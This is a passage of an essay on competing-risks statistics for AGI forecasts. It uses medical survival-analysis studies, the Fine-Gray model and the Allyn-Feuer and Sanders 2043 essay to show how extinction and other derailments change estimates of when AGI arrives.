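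He proves that these are the two extremes. If the event times and censoring are fixed, the naive figure at the end of follow-up is highest when every competing event comes before every event of interest. The naive error is zero throughout only when every competing event comes after the last event of interest.

To place real data between these extremes, Espuny-Pujol defines an Order Index. It pairs every event of interest with every competing event and measures the share of pairs in which the competing event came first. The ten futures contain 4 × 3 = 12 such pairs, and catastrophe came first in seven of them, so the index is 0.58. An index of 0 means that every AGI arrival came before any catastrophe, and 1 means the reverse.

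### The Total Overestimation Diagnostic

Espuny-Pujol calls the excess over 100 percent, which the previous section used as a check, the Total Overestimation Diagnostic. It equals the sum of the naive errors for AGI and catastrophe. In the ten futures, 58.9 + 41.7 + 24 is about 124.5 percent, so the diagnostic is 24.5 points. The AGI error is 14.9 points and the catastrophe error is 9.7 (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding).

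Neither part can be negative, so the diagnostic is an upper limit on the error for AGI alone. A reader can use it to audit any published analysis that gives naive curves for both events and the event-free survival, without seeing the underlying histories. A diagnostic of 2 points would mean that the naive AGI figure is at most 2 points too high. With 24.5 points, the reader has to calculate the cumulative incidence directly.

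Espuny-Pujol also used 80,000 simulated datasets to derive a rule for estimating how the total divides between the events. The error for the event of interest is roughly the diagnostic times (0.13 + 0.79 × the Order Index). In the ten futures, this gives 14.5 points, and the true error is 14.9. The rule was off by 0.7 points on average on six real medical datasets, which is a small test. Anyone who has the individual histories can calculate the error exactly, so the rule is mostly useful for showing how much order matters.

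Stopping runs early at random makes the diagnostic noisier but barely changes its average. Espuny-Pujol simulated five levels of censoring, all independent of the events. The average total error at five years stayed between 20.7 and 20.9 points, while its standard deviation across repeated simulations grew from 2.7 points with no censoring to 12.1 with the heaviest. A forecaster short of computing time can therefore cut runs off at random without biasing her curve, but she will need more runs to get the same precision.

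### How large the error is in medicine

In the six medical datasets, the error ranges from less than half a point to almost 15 points. The table shows competing events as a share of all observed events. The error is the naive figure minus the cumulative incidence, calculated before rounding.

| Dataset | Patients | Share of competing events | Order Index | Naive figure | Cumulative incidence | Error, in points | Total diagnostic, in points |
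|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease, drug trial | 170 | 39% | 0.60 | 11.5% | 11.1% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Melanoma | 205 | 20% | 0.53 | 35.5% | 33.9% | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Liver disease, larger cohort | 418 | 14% | 0.39 | 55.8% | 52.7% | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| Acute myeloid leukemia | 646 | 40% | 0.60 | 44.7% | 36.9% | 7.7 | 13.7 |
| Liver transplant waiting list | 815 | 91% | 0.41 | 16.1% | 8.1% | 8.1 | 14.2 |
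| Blood condition that can become cancer | 241 | 71% | 0.50 | 38.6% | 24.1% | 14.6 | 28.7 |

The last row has the largest error. After 25 years, 58 of the 241 patients had developed cancer, 145 had died without it and 38 had experienced neither event. The cumulative incidence is 58 out of 241, or 24 percent, but the naive method gave almost 39 percent.

Espuny-Pujol uses the leukemia patients and the liver drug trial to argue that the frequency of competing events can't explain the error by itself. Competing events made up about 40 percent of all events in both, yet the error was 7.7 points for the leukemia patients and 0.4 for the drug trial. Competing events' share of all events can't explain that difference, but neither can the order of events, since both datasets have almost the same Order Index. A more likely reason is that few patients in the drug trial had any event. Censoring ended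 observation for 89 percent of them, against 42 percent of the leukemia patients, and the naive error becomes large only when there are many competing events. The 100-patient example is better evidence for the effect of order, because it swaps events and keeps everything else the same.

*Kaplan-Meier survival analysis overestimates cumulative incidence of health-related events* (2018), a broader review, also found a substantial error. This meta-analysis covered 77 studies that had used both methods and pooled the results of 55. On average, the naive estimate was 1.41 times the cumulative incidence (95 percent confidence interval 1.36 to 1.47). The ratio was 2.36 in studies with high rates of competing events and 2.60 in studies of liver disease. For the ten simulated futures, it is 1.34. Researchers may be more likely to report both estimates when they expect them to differ, in which case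 the average ratio for medicine as a whole would be lower.

Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2020), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, found a smaller average overestimate in a sample that did not depend on published comparisons. Ten organizations supplied data from 17 clinical trials, covering 186 types of side effect. The naive estimate was on average 1.21 times the Aalen–Johansen estimate, though some individual errors were much larger.

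They also measured the opposite mistake, dividing the number of patients with a side effect by the number who started, as if everyone had been followed to the end. The forecaster makes this mistake when she counts the stopped run as a history without AGI. It understated the risk by only about 3 percent on average, because competing events had left few patients to censor, but by as much as 70 percent in extreme cases.

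The definition of a competing event affected the estimates nearly as much as the method did. Stegherr and colleagues counted stopping treatment as a competing event because it ended the recording of side effects. When they counted only death, the Aalen–Johansen estimate was on average 1.17 times as high. An AGI forecaster must similarly decide which collapses count as competing events, and that choice can change her estimate a lot, as it did with the collapse that ended in recovery.

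The error grows with longer follow-up. Saleh, Nadler and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Competing Risks on Estimates of Recurrence Risk*, examined meta-analyses of early breast cancer. They didn't have the patients' records, so they used a statistical model to estimate the error from published curves and event counts. The correct figure was lower than the naive one by an average of 2.2 percent in years 0 to 4 after treatment and 18.9 percent beyond year 10. The error was also larger for rarer outcomes, at 28.4 percent for cancer that returned in the same place compared with 6.7 percent for death from breast cancer.

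This is good evidence about the method, because researchers can compare the naive figure for patients with what actually happened. The naive figure is too high by enough to change medical decisions. The same arithmetic applies to simulated futures.

A forecaster can't use the medical ratios to estimate the error in her own AGI forecast, because they depend on how often and how early patients die, switch treatment or get a transplant, and those rates are unrelated to the risk of extinction. With the previous section's hazards of 4 percent a year for AGI and 1 percent for catastrophe, the ratio after 25 years is only 1.11. For it to reach the 1.41 found in hospital patients, the hazard of catastrophe would have to be about 3.6 percent a year, and catastrophe would come before AGI in about 40 percent of histories within those 25 years.

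## Cause-specific and subdistribution hazards

The AGI hazard in the examples so far, a(t), is a cause-specific hazard. It is the number of arrivals in a short period divided by the number of histories in which neither AGI nor catastrophe has happened yet. Medical statisticians often use a second rate, the subdistribution hazard, which is the same number of arrivals divided by the number of histories in which AGI has not arrived, including those that ended in catastrophe. A policy can affect the two rates differently, so a forecaster needs to know which one she is looking at.

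The table follows 10,000 histories with constant hazards of 4 percent a year for AGI and 1 percent for catastrophe.

| Year | Neither event yet | Ended in catastrophe | AGI arrivals per year | Cause-specific hazard | Subdistribution hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 400 | 4% | 4.0% |
| 25 | 2,865 | 1,427 | 115 | 4% | 2.7% |
| 50 | 821 | 1,836 | 33 | 4% | 1.2% |
| 75 | 235 | 1,953 | 9 | 4% | 0.4% |

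At year 25, AGI is arriving in about 115 histories a year. That is 4 percent of the 2,865 histories in which it still could arrive (the cause-specific hazard) and 2.7 percent of the 4,292 in which it hasn't arrived (the subdistribution hazard). In the surviving histories, researchers are as likely to succeed in year 75 as in year 1. The subdistribution hazard falls only because its denominator includes a growing share of ruined histories.

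The extra cases in the denominator can still be alive. In *Trends in COVID-19 hospital outcomes in England before and after vaccine introduction* (2021), the event of interest is death in hospital, and patients who have gone home stay in the denominator.

### Converting one rate into the other

Across all histories, AGI arrives at the rate a(t)S(t), which adds up over time to F(t). Dividing this rate by S(t) gives back the cause-specific hazard. Dividing it by 1 − F(t), the probability that AGI hasn't arrived, gives the subdistribution hazard:

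λ(t) = a(t) × S(t) ÷ (1 − F(t))

At year 25, the probability that neither AGI nor a competing event has occurred (S) is 0.287, and the probability that AGI has not arrived (1 − F) is 0.429. The subdistribution hazard λ is therefore the cause-specific hazard of 4 percent a year × 0.287 ÷ 0.429, or 2.7 percent a year.

Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, call the fraction S ÷ (1 − F) the reduction factor. It is the share of the larger denominator in which AGI can still arrive, here 67 percent at year 25 and 11 percent at year 75. It starts at 1, so the two rates are equal at first, and it initially falls at the rate of the catastrophe hazard. The paper compares hazards that are highest early, constant, or highest late. The factor fell fastest when the competing hazard was highest early, and the timing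 of the event of interest mattered less. The two rates would therefore diverge quickly in a forecast that puts the highest catastrophe hazard in the next decade.

### Why ruined histories stay in the denominator

*Multiple imputation of missing covariates when using the Fine-Gray model* (2024) gives a definition that explains why an extinct civilization can be counted among those that have yet to build AGI. Every history gets an arrival date, which is infinity if another event comes first. F(t) is then the probability that this date is no later than t. A history that ended in 2045 without AGI and one in which AGI arrives in 2300 both have arrival dates later than 2060, so both count as histories without AGI in 2060.

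Since every history now has a date for the same event, the formula for a single kind of event works again:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du)

By year 25 the cumulative subdistribution hazard is 0.846, and 1 − e^(−0.846) gives the correct cumulative incidence of 57.1 percent. The cumulative cause-specific hazard is 1, for which the same formula gives the naive 63.2 percent. Someone who has the whole curve of the subdistribution hazard λ(t) can therefore recover F(t) without knowing the hazard of catastrophe, because λ(t) already includes the effect of catastrophe through the reduction factor.

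The previous section's ten simulated futures show the same thing with counts. The runs that ended in catastrophe in years 8, 12 and 30 now stay in the denominator. A computer failure stopped one of the six live runs in year 20, but runs that had already ended in catastrophe could not be lost this way. To keep the proportions right, the method counts each run that ended in catastrophe before year 20 as 5/6 of a run from then on.

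| AGI arrives in year | Live histories | Ruined histories, weighted | Arrival as share of live histories | Arrival as share of both | Cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 15 | 7 | 2 | 14.3% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 25 | 5 | 1.67 | 20.0% | 15.0% | 32% |
| 35 | 3 | 2.67 | 33.3% | 17.6% | 44% |

Multiplying the chances of no arrival in the fifth column gives 0.900 × 0.889 × 0.850 × 0.824, or 56 percent, so the probability of AGI by year 50 is 44 percent, exactly the Aalen–Johansen estimate. Kaplan–Meier uses the same multiplication but with only the live histories in the denominators, which gave the naive estimate of 58.9 percent.

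### Halving one hazard at a time

Suppose an arms-control agreement halves the hazard of catastrophe, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, and has no effect on AI research. Suppose a different policy, such as a limit on computing power, halves the hazard of AGI from 4 percent to 2 percent and has no effect on the hazard of catastrophe. After 25 years the results are:

| | AGI has arrived | Catastrophe came first | Neither yet | Naive probability of AGI |
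|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 57.1% | 14.3% | 28.7% | 63.2% |
| Catastrophe hazard halved | 60.0% | 7.5% | 32.5% | 63.2% |
| AGI hazard halved | 35.2% | 17.6% | 47.2% | 39.3% |

The arms-control agreement leaves AGI's cause-specific hazard at 4 percent but makes AGI more likely to arrive. By year 25, catastrophe has come first in about 680 fewer histories out of 10,000. AGI has arrived in about 300 more, and neither event has happened in about 380 more. *Methods of competing risks flexible parametric modeling for estimation of the risk*, a study of HIV patients, explains that a factor can make an event more likely directly, by raising the event's own hazard, or indirectly, by lowering the hazard of its competitors. The agreement doesn't change the naive probability, so a forecaster who used it would conclude that preventing extinction has no effect on whether AGI arrives.

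The limit on computing power makes catastrophe more likely to come before AGI, even though it doesn't raise the hazard of catastrophe in any year. AGI takes longer to arrive, so more histories have a catastrophe first. The limit doesn't necessarily cause more catastrophes overall. If the hazard of catastrophe stayed at 1 percent a year after AGI arrived, the chance of a catastrophe within 25 years, before or after AGI, would be 22.1 percent with or without the limit. We can't tell from these two rates whether AGI would raise or lower that hazard.

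The cause-specific hazard shows that the agreement doesn't change the pace of AI development in worlds where neither AGI nor a competing event has happened yet. The agreement still changes the probability that AGI arrives by a given date, and the subdistribution hazard reflects this.

### The Fine–Gray model

A forecaster with thousands of simulated histories, half of which include a treaty, can fit a regression to estimate how much the treaty changes the outcome. For a single kind of event, the standard choice is the Cox model, which assumes that the treaty multiplies the hazard by the same number, the hazard ratio, at every date. A ratio above 1 then always means a higher probability of the event. *Estimation of the adjusted cause‐specific cumulative probability using flexible regression models* notes that this need not hold when there are competing risks, because the probability of one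 event then depends on the hazards of all of them.

Fine and Gray (1999), in *A proportional hazards model for the subdistribution of a competing risk*, restored the link by applying Cox's assumption to the subdistribution hazard:

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here x is 1 in runs with the treaty and 0 in runs without it, λ₀(t) is the rate without it, and e^β is the subdistribution hazard ratio. The model estimates β by going through the arrivals one at a time and comparing the history in which AGI arrived with all the others in the larger denominator. Because F(t) depends on this rate alone, the model also gives probabilities directly:

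1 − F(t | x) = (1 − F₀(t))^(e^(βx))

If the ratio were 0.5 and the probability of AGI without the treaty were 57.1 percent, the probability with it would be 1 − 0.429^0.5, or 34.5 percent. This is close to the 35.2 percent that comes from halving the cause-specific hazard. The two differ because halving the cause-specific hazard also changes the reduction factor.

The Fine–Gray model assumes that the subdistribution hazard ratio is constant over time, which is usually false if the cause-specific ratios are constant. Under the arms-control agreement, AGI's cause-specific ratio is exactly 1 throughout, but its subdistribution ratio rises from 1 at the start to 1.22 at year 25 and 2.25 by year 75. A Fine–Gray regression on such runs would give a single ratio. *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* (2026), which compares the two regressions on simulated trials, describes that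 ratio as a time-averaged summary. Its value would depend on how many years the forecaster had simulated.

The two ratios can differ widely in real data. Putter and colleagues analyzed 1,835 adults who had stem cell transplants for chronic myeloid leukemia, of whom 421 relapsed and 641 died without relapsing. For relapse, the cause-specific ratio between high-risk and low-risk patients was 3.1, and the Fine–Gray ratio was 1.9. High-risk patients also died sooner, so fewer of them lived long enough to relapse. For death without relapse, the ratios were closer, at 3.3 and 2.7, because those deaths tended to occur before many patients had relapsed.

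### Extinct civilizations as "at risk"

Many statisticians dislike the subdistribution hazard because it describes no real group of people. Andersen and Keiding, in *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multistate models*, proposed three principles for checking whether a quantity has a practical interpretation. Putter and colleagues write that the subdistribution hazard, taken as a hazard, violates them. Its main problem is that it keeps patients "at risk" after death. According to *Wild Bootstrap for Counting Process-Based Statistics* (2023), Fine and Gray's original paper discussed why the term "risk set" is misleading here. *Stepwise Fine and Gray* (2025), which extends their model to patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, calls the rate "uninterpretable" and explains that researchers use it anyway because it rises and falls with the cumulative incidence.

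One reply to Andersen and Keiding's objection is that the subdistribution time has a clear meaning even if the population behind the subdistribution hazard isn't real. *Design aspects of COVID-19 treatment trials* (2020) takes up the objection and, in one example, interprets this time as the day a patient comes off a ventilator alive. A patient who dies on the ventilator has no such day. In AGI forecasting, the equivalent is the year AGI arrives, if it ever does, which is just as easy to understand.

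In a more technical reply, Putter and colleagues show that an analyst can get the same Fine–Gray estimate from live cases only, by adjusting the calculation with the estimated reduction factor. The two calculations match exactly when the input is a category, such as treaty or no treaty, and the analyst estimates the factor separately for each category. Keeping the dead in the denominator is therefore a computational convenience and doesn't require believing that anything can still happen to them.

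I think this settles whether the estimates are valid, but Putter and colleagues point out that the rate is no use for updating, which matters a lot for forecasting. Suppose 25 years pass with neither AGI nor catastrophe. With constant cause-specific hazards, the chance of AGI in the next 25 years is again 57.1 percent. A forecaster who kept using her old subdistribution hazard would get 38.1 percent, because its denominator still includes the histories in which everyone had died by then. She would have to recalculate the rate from the histories that were still open at the new starting date. The cause-specific hazards don't need this correction.

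### Ratios that look like causes

Readers often mistake a subdistribution hazard ratio for a causal effect on the event itself. In the example, limiting computing power doesn't change the cause-specific hazard of catastrophe, so the cause-specific hazard ratio is 1. But the limit makes the subdistribution hazard of catastrophe, accumulated over 25 years, 1.26 times as high. A reader who saw a hazard ratio of 1.26 for extinction might wrongly conclude that the limit provokes wars or pandemics.

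Kim (2024), in *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*, reports a similar pattern in a retrospective comparison of two kinds of transplant. Patients who received cord blood were much less likely to develop chronic graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's cells attack the patient's body. For the competing events, which were relapse or death without that disease, the cause-specific hazard ratio was 1.41 and not statistically significant (p = 0.10), while the subdistribution hazard ratio was 1.79 (p = 0.006). At least part of the difference arises because fewer cord blood patients developed the disease first, which left more of them exposed to the competing events.

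Kim also warns against concluding that cord blood prevents graft-versus-host disease, since some patients died or relapsed before they could develop it. This warning seems too cautious for these data. The cause-specific ratio for the disease was 0.3, the same as the subdistribution ratio, so the disease was much rarer even among patients who had not yet died or relapsed. Competing events could explain this only if they had removed the patients most prone to the disease.

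The usual defense of the two ratios is that each suits a different question. *Clarifying the interpretation of subdistribution hazard ratios in competing-risk analyses*, a comment on a thyroid study, recommends the cause-specific ratio for studying whether an exposure contributes to a disease, and links the subdistribution ratio to the probability of getting it. Reeve and Held (2025), in *Competing Risks Survival Analysis*, give much the same rule and add that reporting both often helps.

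The cause-specific hazard ratio isn't automatically causal either. *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* shows that, when the events are related, the ratio can differ from a treatment's effect on the event in the absence of competing risks. If wars tend to end the histories in which AI is advancing fastest, a treaty that prevents wars keeps those histories in the denominator. AGI's cause-specific hazard would then rise even if the treaty did nothing for AI research. A forecaster can check for this by rerunning the same histories with and without the treaty.

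### Totals above 100 percent

Analysts interested in both events often fit a Fine–Gray model to each. The two probabilities can then add up to more than 100 percent, as they can with the naive method. In *Fine-Gray subdistribution hazard models to simultaneously estimate the absolute risk*, Austin, Steyerberg and Putter (2021) fitted two such models to 9,479 heart attack patients in Ontario, one for death from cardiovascular causes and one for death from anything else. For 4.9 percent of the patients, the estimated probabilities of dying within five years added up to more than 100 percent. These patients were sicker than the rest and older, with an average age of 85 against 67. When Austin and colleagues combined two cause-specific models instead, no patient's total exceeded 100 percent.

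In the base example without any policy, AGI eventually comes first in 80 percent of histories and catastrophe in 20 percent. Suppose faster technological progress doubles both subdistribution hazards. The Fine–Gray formula then gives long-run probabilities of 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent, for AGI and 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent, for catastrophe, a total of 132 percent. If it instead doubles both cause-specific hazards, both events happen sooner and the long-run split stays at 80 and 20.

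The first model gives AGI a probability of 96 percent, which leaves only 4 percent for catastrophe, but the second model is not constrained by that limit. Austin and colleagues prove that if an input affects both events and can take any value, some value of it pushes the total probability above 100 percent. In one of their calculations, each event has a baseline probability of 45 percent and the input raises both. With a moderate effect, the total exceeds 100 percent for 38 percent of the population.

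Austin and colleagues still defend using the Fine–Gray model for a single event. It shows which factors raise or lower the event's probability, which cause-specific hazard ratios alone don't show, and its estimates are better than those of a Cox model that ignores competing risks. Bonneville, de Wreede and Putter (2024), in *Why you should avoid using multiple Fine-Gray models*, accept that one Fine–Gray model may be defensible when the other events are only a nuisance, but this is rarely true of extinction in AGI forecasting.

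Bonneville and colleagues say that combining cause-specific models keeps the total probability at or below 100 percent by design. That is true of the exact formula, but Zucker and Gorfine (2022), in *Revisiting the Cumulative Incidence Function With Competing Risks Data*, found that two common ways of estimating it can give totals above 100 percent at the last observed event. The estimates differ much only when few cases remain at the end, so a forecaster can largely avoid the problem by running more simulations.

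### Building with one rate and summarizing with the other

A forecaster should build her model from the two cause-specific hazards, because each is a belief about a world that still exists. One example is Davidson's estimate of a 1-in-66 chance of developing AGI in the next year.

Subdistribution hazards are hard to choose directly, because a value that looks plausible can imply impossible probabilities. If a forecaster assumed a constant subdistribution hazard of 4 percent a year for AGI and a cause-specific hazard of 1 percent a year for catastrophe, then by year 46 AGI would have arrived in 84 percent of histories and catastrophe would have come first in the other 16 percent. No histories would remain, but the formula would still add AGI arrivals in later years. Bonneville and colleagues give a similar example and explain that if there is any chance AGI never arrives, its subdistribution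 hazard has to fall to zero in the long run, fast enough that its cumulative total stays finite.

In medicine, the choice between cause-specific and subdistribution hazard models often makes little difference to predictions. Bonneville and colleagues cite comparisons in transplant, heart disease and sarcoma patients in which both approaches predicted about equally well. They suggest that flexible baseline rates make up for some wrong assumptions, and that the reduction factor matters less over short follow-up. The second reason applies less to AGI forecasts, which can run for most of a century.

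The subdistribution hazard ratio summarizes an effect on the probability of arrival better than the cause-specific ratio does. The arms-control agreement has a cause-specific ratio of 1 for AGI, which suggests no effect. With the agreement, the subdistribution hazard accumulated over 25 years is 1.08 times as high, which shows that arrival has become more likely. Readers can still easily mistake this for an 8 percent rise in the probability, which actually goes from 57.1 to 60.0 percent, a relative rise of about 5 percent.

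A Fine–Gray model with one constant ratio can't capture the effects of some policies. Suppose a cautious approach to AI halves the hazard of AGI and cuts the hazard of catastrophe by three quarters. The probability of AGI within 25 years falls from 57.1 to 38.2 percent. But the two curves cross after about a century, and by year 150 AGI is more likely under the cautious approach, at 85.8 percent against 80.0. The model can't reproduce this because its curves never cross, so caution must make AGI either less likely at every date or more likely at every date.

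## The case for forecasting what will actually happen

On the simplest view, "the probability of AGI by 2050" is the probability that someone will actually have built AGI by 2050. This is the cumulative incidence, F(t). Histories in which people die out before building AGI, or in which a war or a ban delays it until 2051, count as histories without AGI by 2050.

Ordinary usage supports this view. When an engineer gives a 60 percent chance that a bridge will open by June, listeners assume she has allowed for the possibility that the contractor goes bankrupt. A government deciding how much to spend on preparing for AGI needs to know how likely AGI is to actually arrive.

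Readers can also check a real-world probability against other forecasts. If one person gives a 95 percent chance of AGI by 2100 and another gives a 10 percent chance that extinction comes first in that period, they can't both be right. If the 95 percent assumes no disruption, the forecasts don't conflict, so neither can be used to check the other.

### Three principles from medical statistics

The three principles of Andersen and Keiding for judging whether a quantity has a practical meaning are:

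- Do not condition on the future.
- Do not regard individuals as at risk after they have died.
- Stick to this world.

The first principle rules out a survival curve for patients who will later relapse, since no doctor knows on the day of surgery who they are. The date of AGI given that AGI arrives also conditions on a future event, and so does the median of 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The principle applies only partly to forecasts, because a forecaster's probabilities are beliefs, and she can condition them on anything without making a mistake. But nobody today knows whether AGI will arrive, so readers can't tell what to expect from a conditional date unless she also gives the probability that AGI arrives.

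The second principle applies fully to AGI forecasts, because an extinct civilization can't build AGI. This principle is a reason to object to the subdistribution hazard, but not to the cumulative incidence.

The third principle rules out the no-disruption probability, including when surveys ask for it by telling respondents to assume science continues undisturbed. *Multistate Models as a Framework for Estimand Specification in Clinical Trials* (2022) has a similar rule that whatever a trial measures should be interpretable "in the real world". It notes that the rule may seem self-evident but that researchers often break it. Another of its principles is that findings should be clearly relevant to treatment decisions.

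Doctors have two reasons to estimate risk in the actual world, where patients can die of other causes. Any estimate for a world without those causes depends on an assumption that the data can't test. It is also of limited use to the patient, because she doesn't live in that world.

The first reason is weaker for AGI than for medicine, because a forecaster's figures for both worlds come from her beliefs. The second is just as strong, because whatever we do about AGI, we will do it in a world where wars and pandemics can happen.

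Andersen and Keiding also had no need to consider who would record the outcome, because a doctor can record a patient's death. After human extinction, nobody would be left to check an AGI forecast. This causes problems for forecasting platforms, as discussed below.

### Ten factors for 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the fullest attempt to include disruption in an AGI forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a contest run by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10 and 45 percent.

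Their milestone is more demanding than most. By 2043, AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and companies must have deployed it at scale. They interpret human cost as $25 an hour, including any robot body. An AGI as intelligent as a person but too expensive for most jobs would not count.

They list ten things that must all go right, and give each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have. The first five are technical:

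- Researchers invent the algorithms (60 percent).
- They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans do (40 percent).
- Running costs fall below $25 an hour (16 percent).
- Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers (60 percent).
- Production of chips and electricity grows enough (46 percent).

The other five are derailments that the world has to avoid.

| Derailment | Chance of avoiding it by 2043 | Chance of avoiding it by 2100 | Could it prevent AGI permanently? |
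|---|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 90% | Only if nobody ever lifts it |
| Delay caused by early AGIs | 90% | 95% | Only if it never ends |
| War | 70% | 90% | Only through extinction or unrecovered collapse |
| Pandemics | 90% | 95% | Only through extinction or unrecovered collapse |
| Severe depression | 95% | 98% | No |
| All five | 37.7% | 71.6% | |

The probabilities for the five technical factors multiply to 1.06 percent, and those for avoiding the five derailments multiply to 37.7 percent, which gives a combined forecast of 0.4 percent. Nearly all of the pessimism is about technology, since the technical factors cut the forecast by a factor of 94 and the derailments by a factor of about 2.7. The title is still literally true only because of the derailments, as the forecast without them would be just over 1 percent.

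The figure for war comes from a 40 percent chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75 percent chance that such a war would push AGI past that year. Most of the 40 percent is for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC made all of the world's advanced AI chips. Six superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) gave a median forecast of 14 percent over five years, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended to 36 percent over fifteen. Their own first guesses were about 30 percent for Taiwan and 10 percent for a global war, but they raised the total because a country that saw a rival about to build AGI would have a reason to attack.

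The estimates for the other derailments rest on less evidence. They count the Great Depression, when patent applications fell by more than 40 percent, as the only depression in about 200 years of American history that slowed technology. That suggests a 10 percent chance of another in 20 years, and they assume that half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043. They assign 5 percent to natural pandemics and 5 percent to engineered ones. They describe their figures for regulation and for delay by AGIs as guesses, which they support with a list of technologies that people have held back, such as human cloning and nuclear power.

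### Delay and permanent prevention

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define a derailment as a delay past 2043, so very little of the 62 percent chance of derailment comes from competing events in the strict sense. If an invasion closed the chip factories in Taiwan, other companies would replace them within years, and a depression would eventually end. Because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI, if it comes by 2043, would most likely come in the last five years of the period, even a short delay could push it past 2043.

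They argue that a war could stop development for decades without preventing AGI by 2100, and that only a lasting inability to build it or a lasting lack of interest would matter. For 2100, they therefore raise the chance of avoiding all five derailments to 72 percent and the overall forecast to 41 percent.

For engineered pandemics, we can roughly separate delay from extinction. One of their calculations starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 3 percent chance that such a pandemic destroys humanity or its potential within 100 years, which is about 0.6 percent over 20 years. They then multiply by ten, assuming that a pandemic bad enough to derail AGI is ten times as likely as one that kills everybody. On that assumption, only about one in ten of these derailments is an extinction, and therefore a competing event.

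The threshold for unrecovered collapse is also high if a forecaster takes it literally, and a war over Taiwan would fall far short of it. According to *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, one forecasting study defines such a collapse as world output staying below $1 trillion a year, or the population staying below 1 million, for at least a million years.

Delays still reduce the probability of AGI by a fixed date such as 2043. A forecaster therefore has to subtract the risk of extinction and also lower the hazard of AGI, a(t), for the years in which war, regulation or a slump might slow research.

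### What has happened since 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote a few months after GPT-4's release, and their forecast is now mainly of historical interest. They doubted the algorithms partly because AI still struggled with apparently easier tasks, such as walking, driving and simulating a worm's nervous system. They noted that Waymo had worked on self-driving cars for 14 years without matching human drivers. Waymo now carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. None of the five derailments has stopped AI development so far.

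This progress is evidence mostly about the first three factors, and much less about cheap robots or about building enough chips and power stations to do most of the world's work. Setting the first two factors to 100 percent and leaving the rest unchanged raises the forecast only to 1.7 percent. Setting the third, running costs, to 100 percent as well raises it to 10.4 percent.

The derailments also lower the forecast more in that case. Without them it would be 27.6 percent, so they take away 17 percentage points, compared with less than one point in the original. A forecaster's views on war and regulation therefore affect her real-world forecast more as she becomes more confident about the technology.

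She shouldn't copy the 37.7 percent, though. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the derailment risks substantially, since there is less time for anything to go wrong. At a steady rate, a 40 percent chance of severe war over 20 years is a 12 percent chance over five.

### Were the conditional probabilities too low?

The replies to the essay mainly objected that its authors had not fully imagined the worlds they were conditioning on. For instance, the probability of avoiding a derailing war is supposed to assume that chip production has already grown enormously. In such a world, many of the new factories would probably be outside Taiwan, so an invasion would do less damage. The 10 percent chance of depression is the historical rate, but an economy in which AI is about to do most of the work might be much less prone to one.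 The technical factors also have a common cause, since better AI helps with algorithms, robots and chip design at once. If the first few steps succeed, the rest should be more likely than they look today.

Small errors of this kind compound. Raising each of the ten probabilities by a fifth of its value, with a cap at 100 percent, would more than quadruple the forecast.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this objection. They recall that in 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of the Republican nomination by multiplying six stages at 50 percent each, although a candidate who had survived five stages would surely have a better than even chance of surviving the sixth. They answer that their figures are properly conditional. For example, they assume that a world on track for AGI builds chip factories far faster than today's world and has a higher risk of war. They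 offer the 41 percent for 2100 as evidence that multiplying ten factors doesn't always give a tiny number.

That answer shows that the method can produce high forecasts, but not that the figures for 2043 are right. In the discussion, one author accepted that the odds for Taiwan might depend too much on where factories are now. He also explained that the first five factors give the chance of AGI if nothing derails it, and the other five give the chance of avoiding derailment in worlds that are otherwise on course. The multiplication makes sense on this reading, but the essay's arguments about derailment sometimes assume that AGI already exists, which would leave little time for a delay.

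A different criticism seems more damaging to the essay as a real-world forecast. The essay has five factors for events that could slow AGI down and none for events that could speed it up, such as an international race or a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI, and a forecast of what will actually happen has to include both. One critic added three accelerating events, each with a 5 percent chance of putting AGI back on course for 2043, which raised the forecast from 0.4 to about 14 percent. With a 1 percent chance for each, the forecast is still about 3 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders hadn't given these events their own probability, and one of them agreed that doing so was reasonable.

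### How forecasting platforms treat a catastrophe

Forecasting platforms seem to ask for real-world probabilities, because their questions are about events. On Metaculus, users answer a date question by spreading their probability over a range of years. If the range has an open upper end, they can put some probability beyond it, and the question resolves there if the event has not happened by the end of the range.

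The range for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) ends in December 2199. In early 2025, users gave a 1.7 percent probability that AGI would not arrive by then. Under Metaculus' general rules, that 1.7 percent covers both a future in which everyone dies in 2045 before building AGI and one in which AGI arrives in 2250. The curve therefore has the form of a cumulative incidence function, though it doesn't show how much of the 1.7 percent is for AGI never arriving.

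In early December 2026, the Metaculus estimate was 15 April 2030. The question page lists a war between China and Taiwan, strong American regulation and a collapse in funding among the factors that could affect the date, so at least some users think about disruption when they forecast.

The milestone is easier than the one in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, quotes part of the definition. Among other things, a single system must reliably pass a two-hour conversation test in which human judges try to expose it as an AI. The quoted part doesn't require the system to do most of the world's work cheaply.

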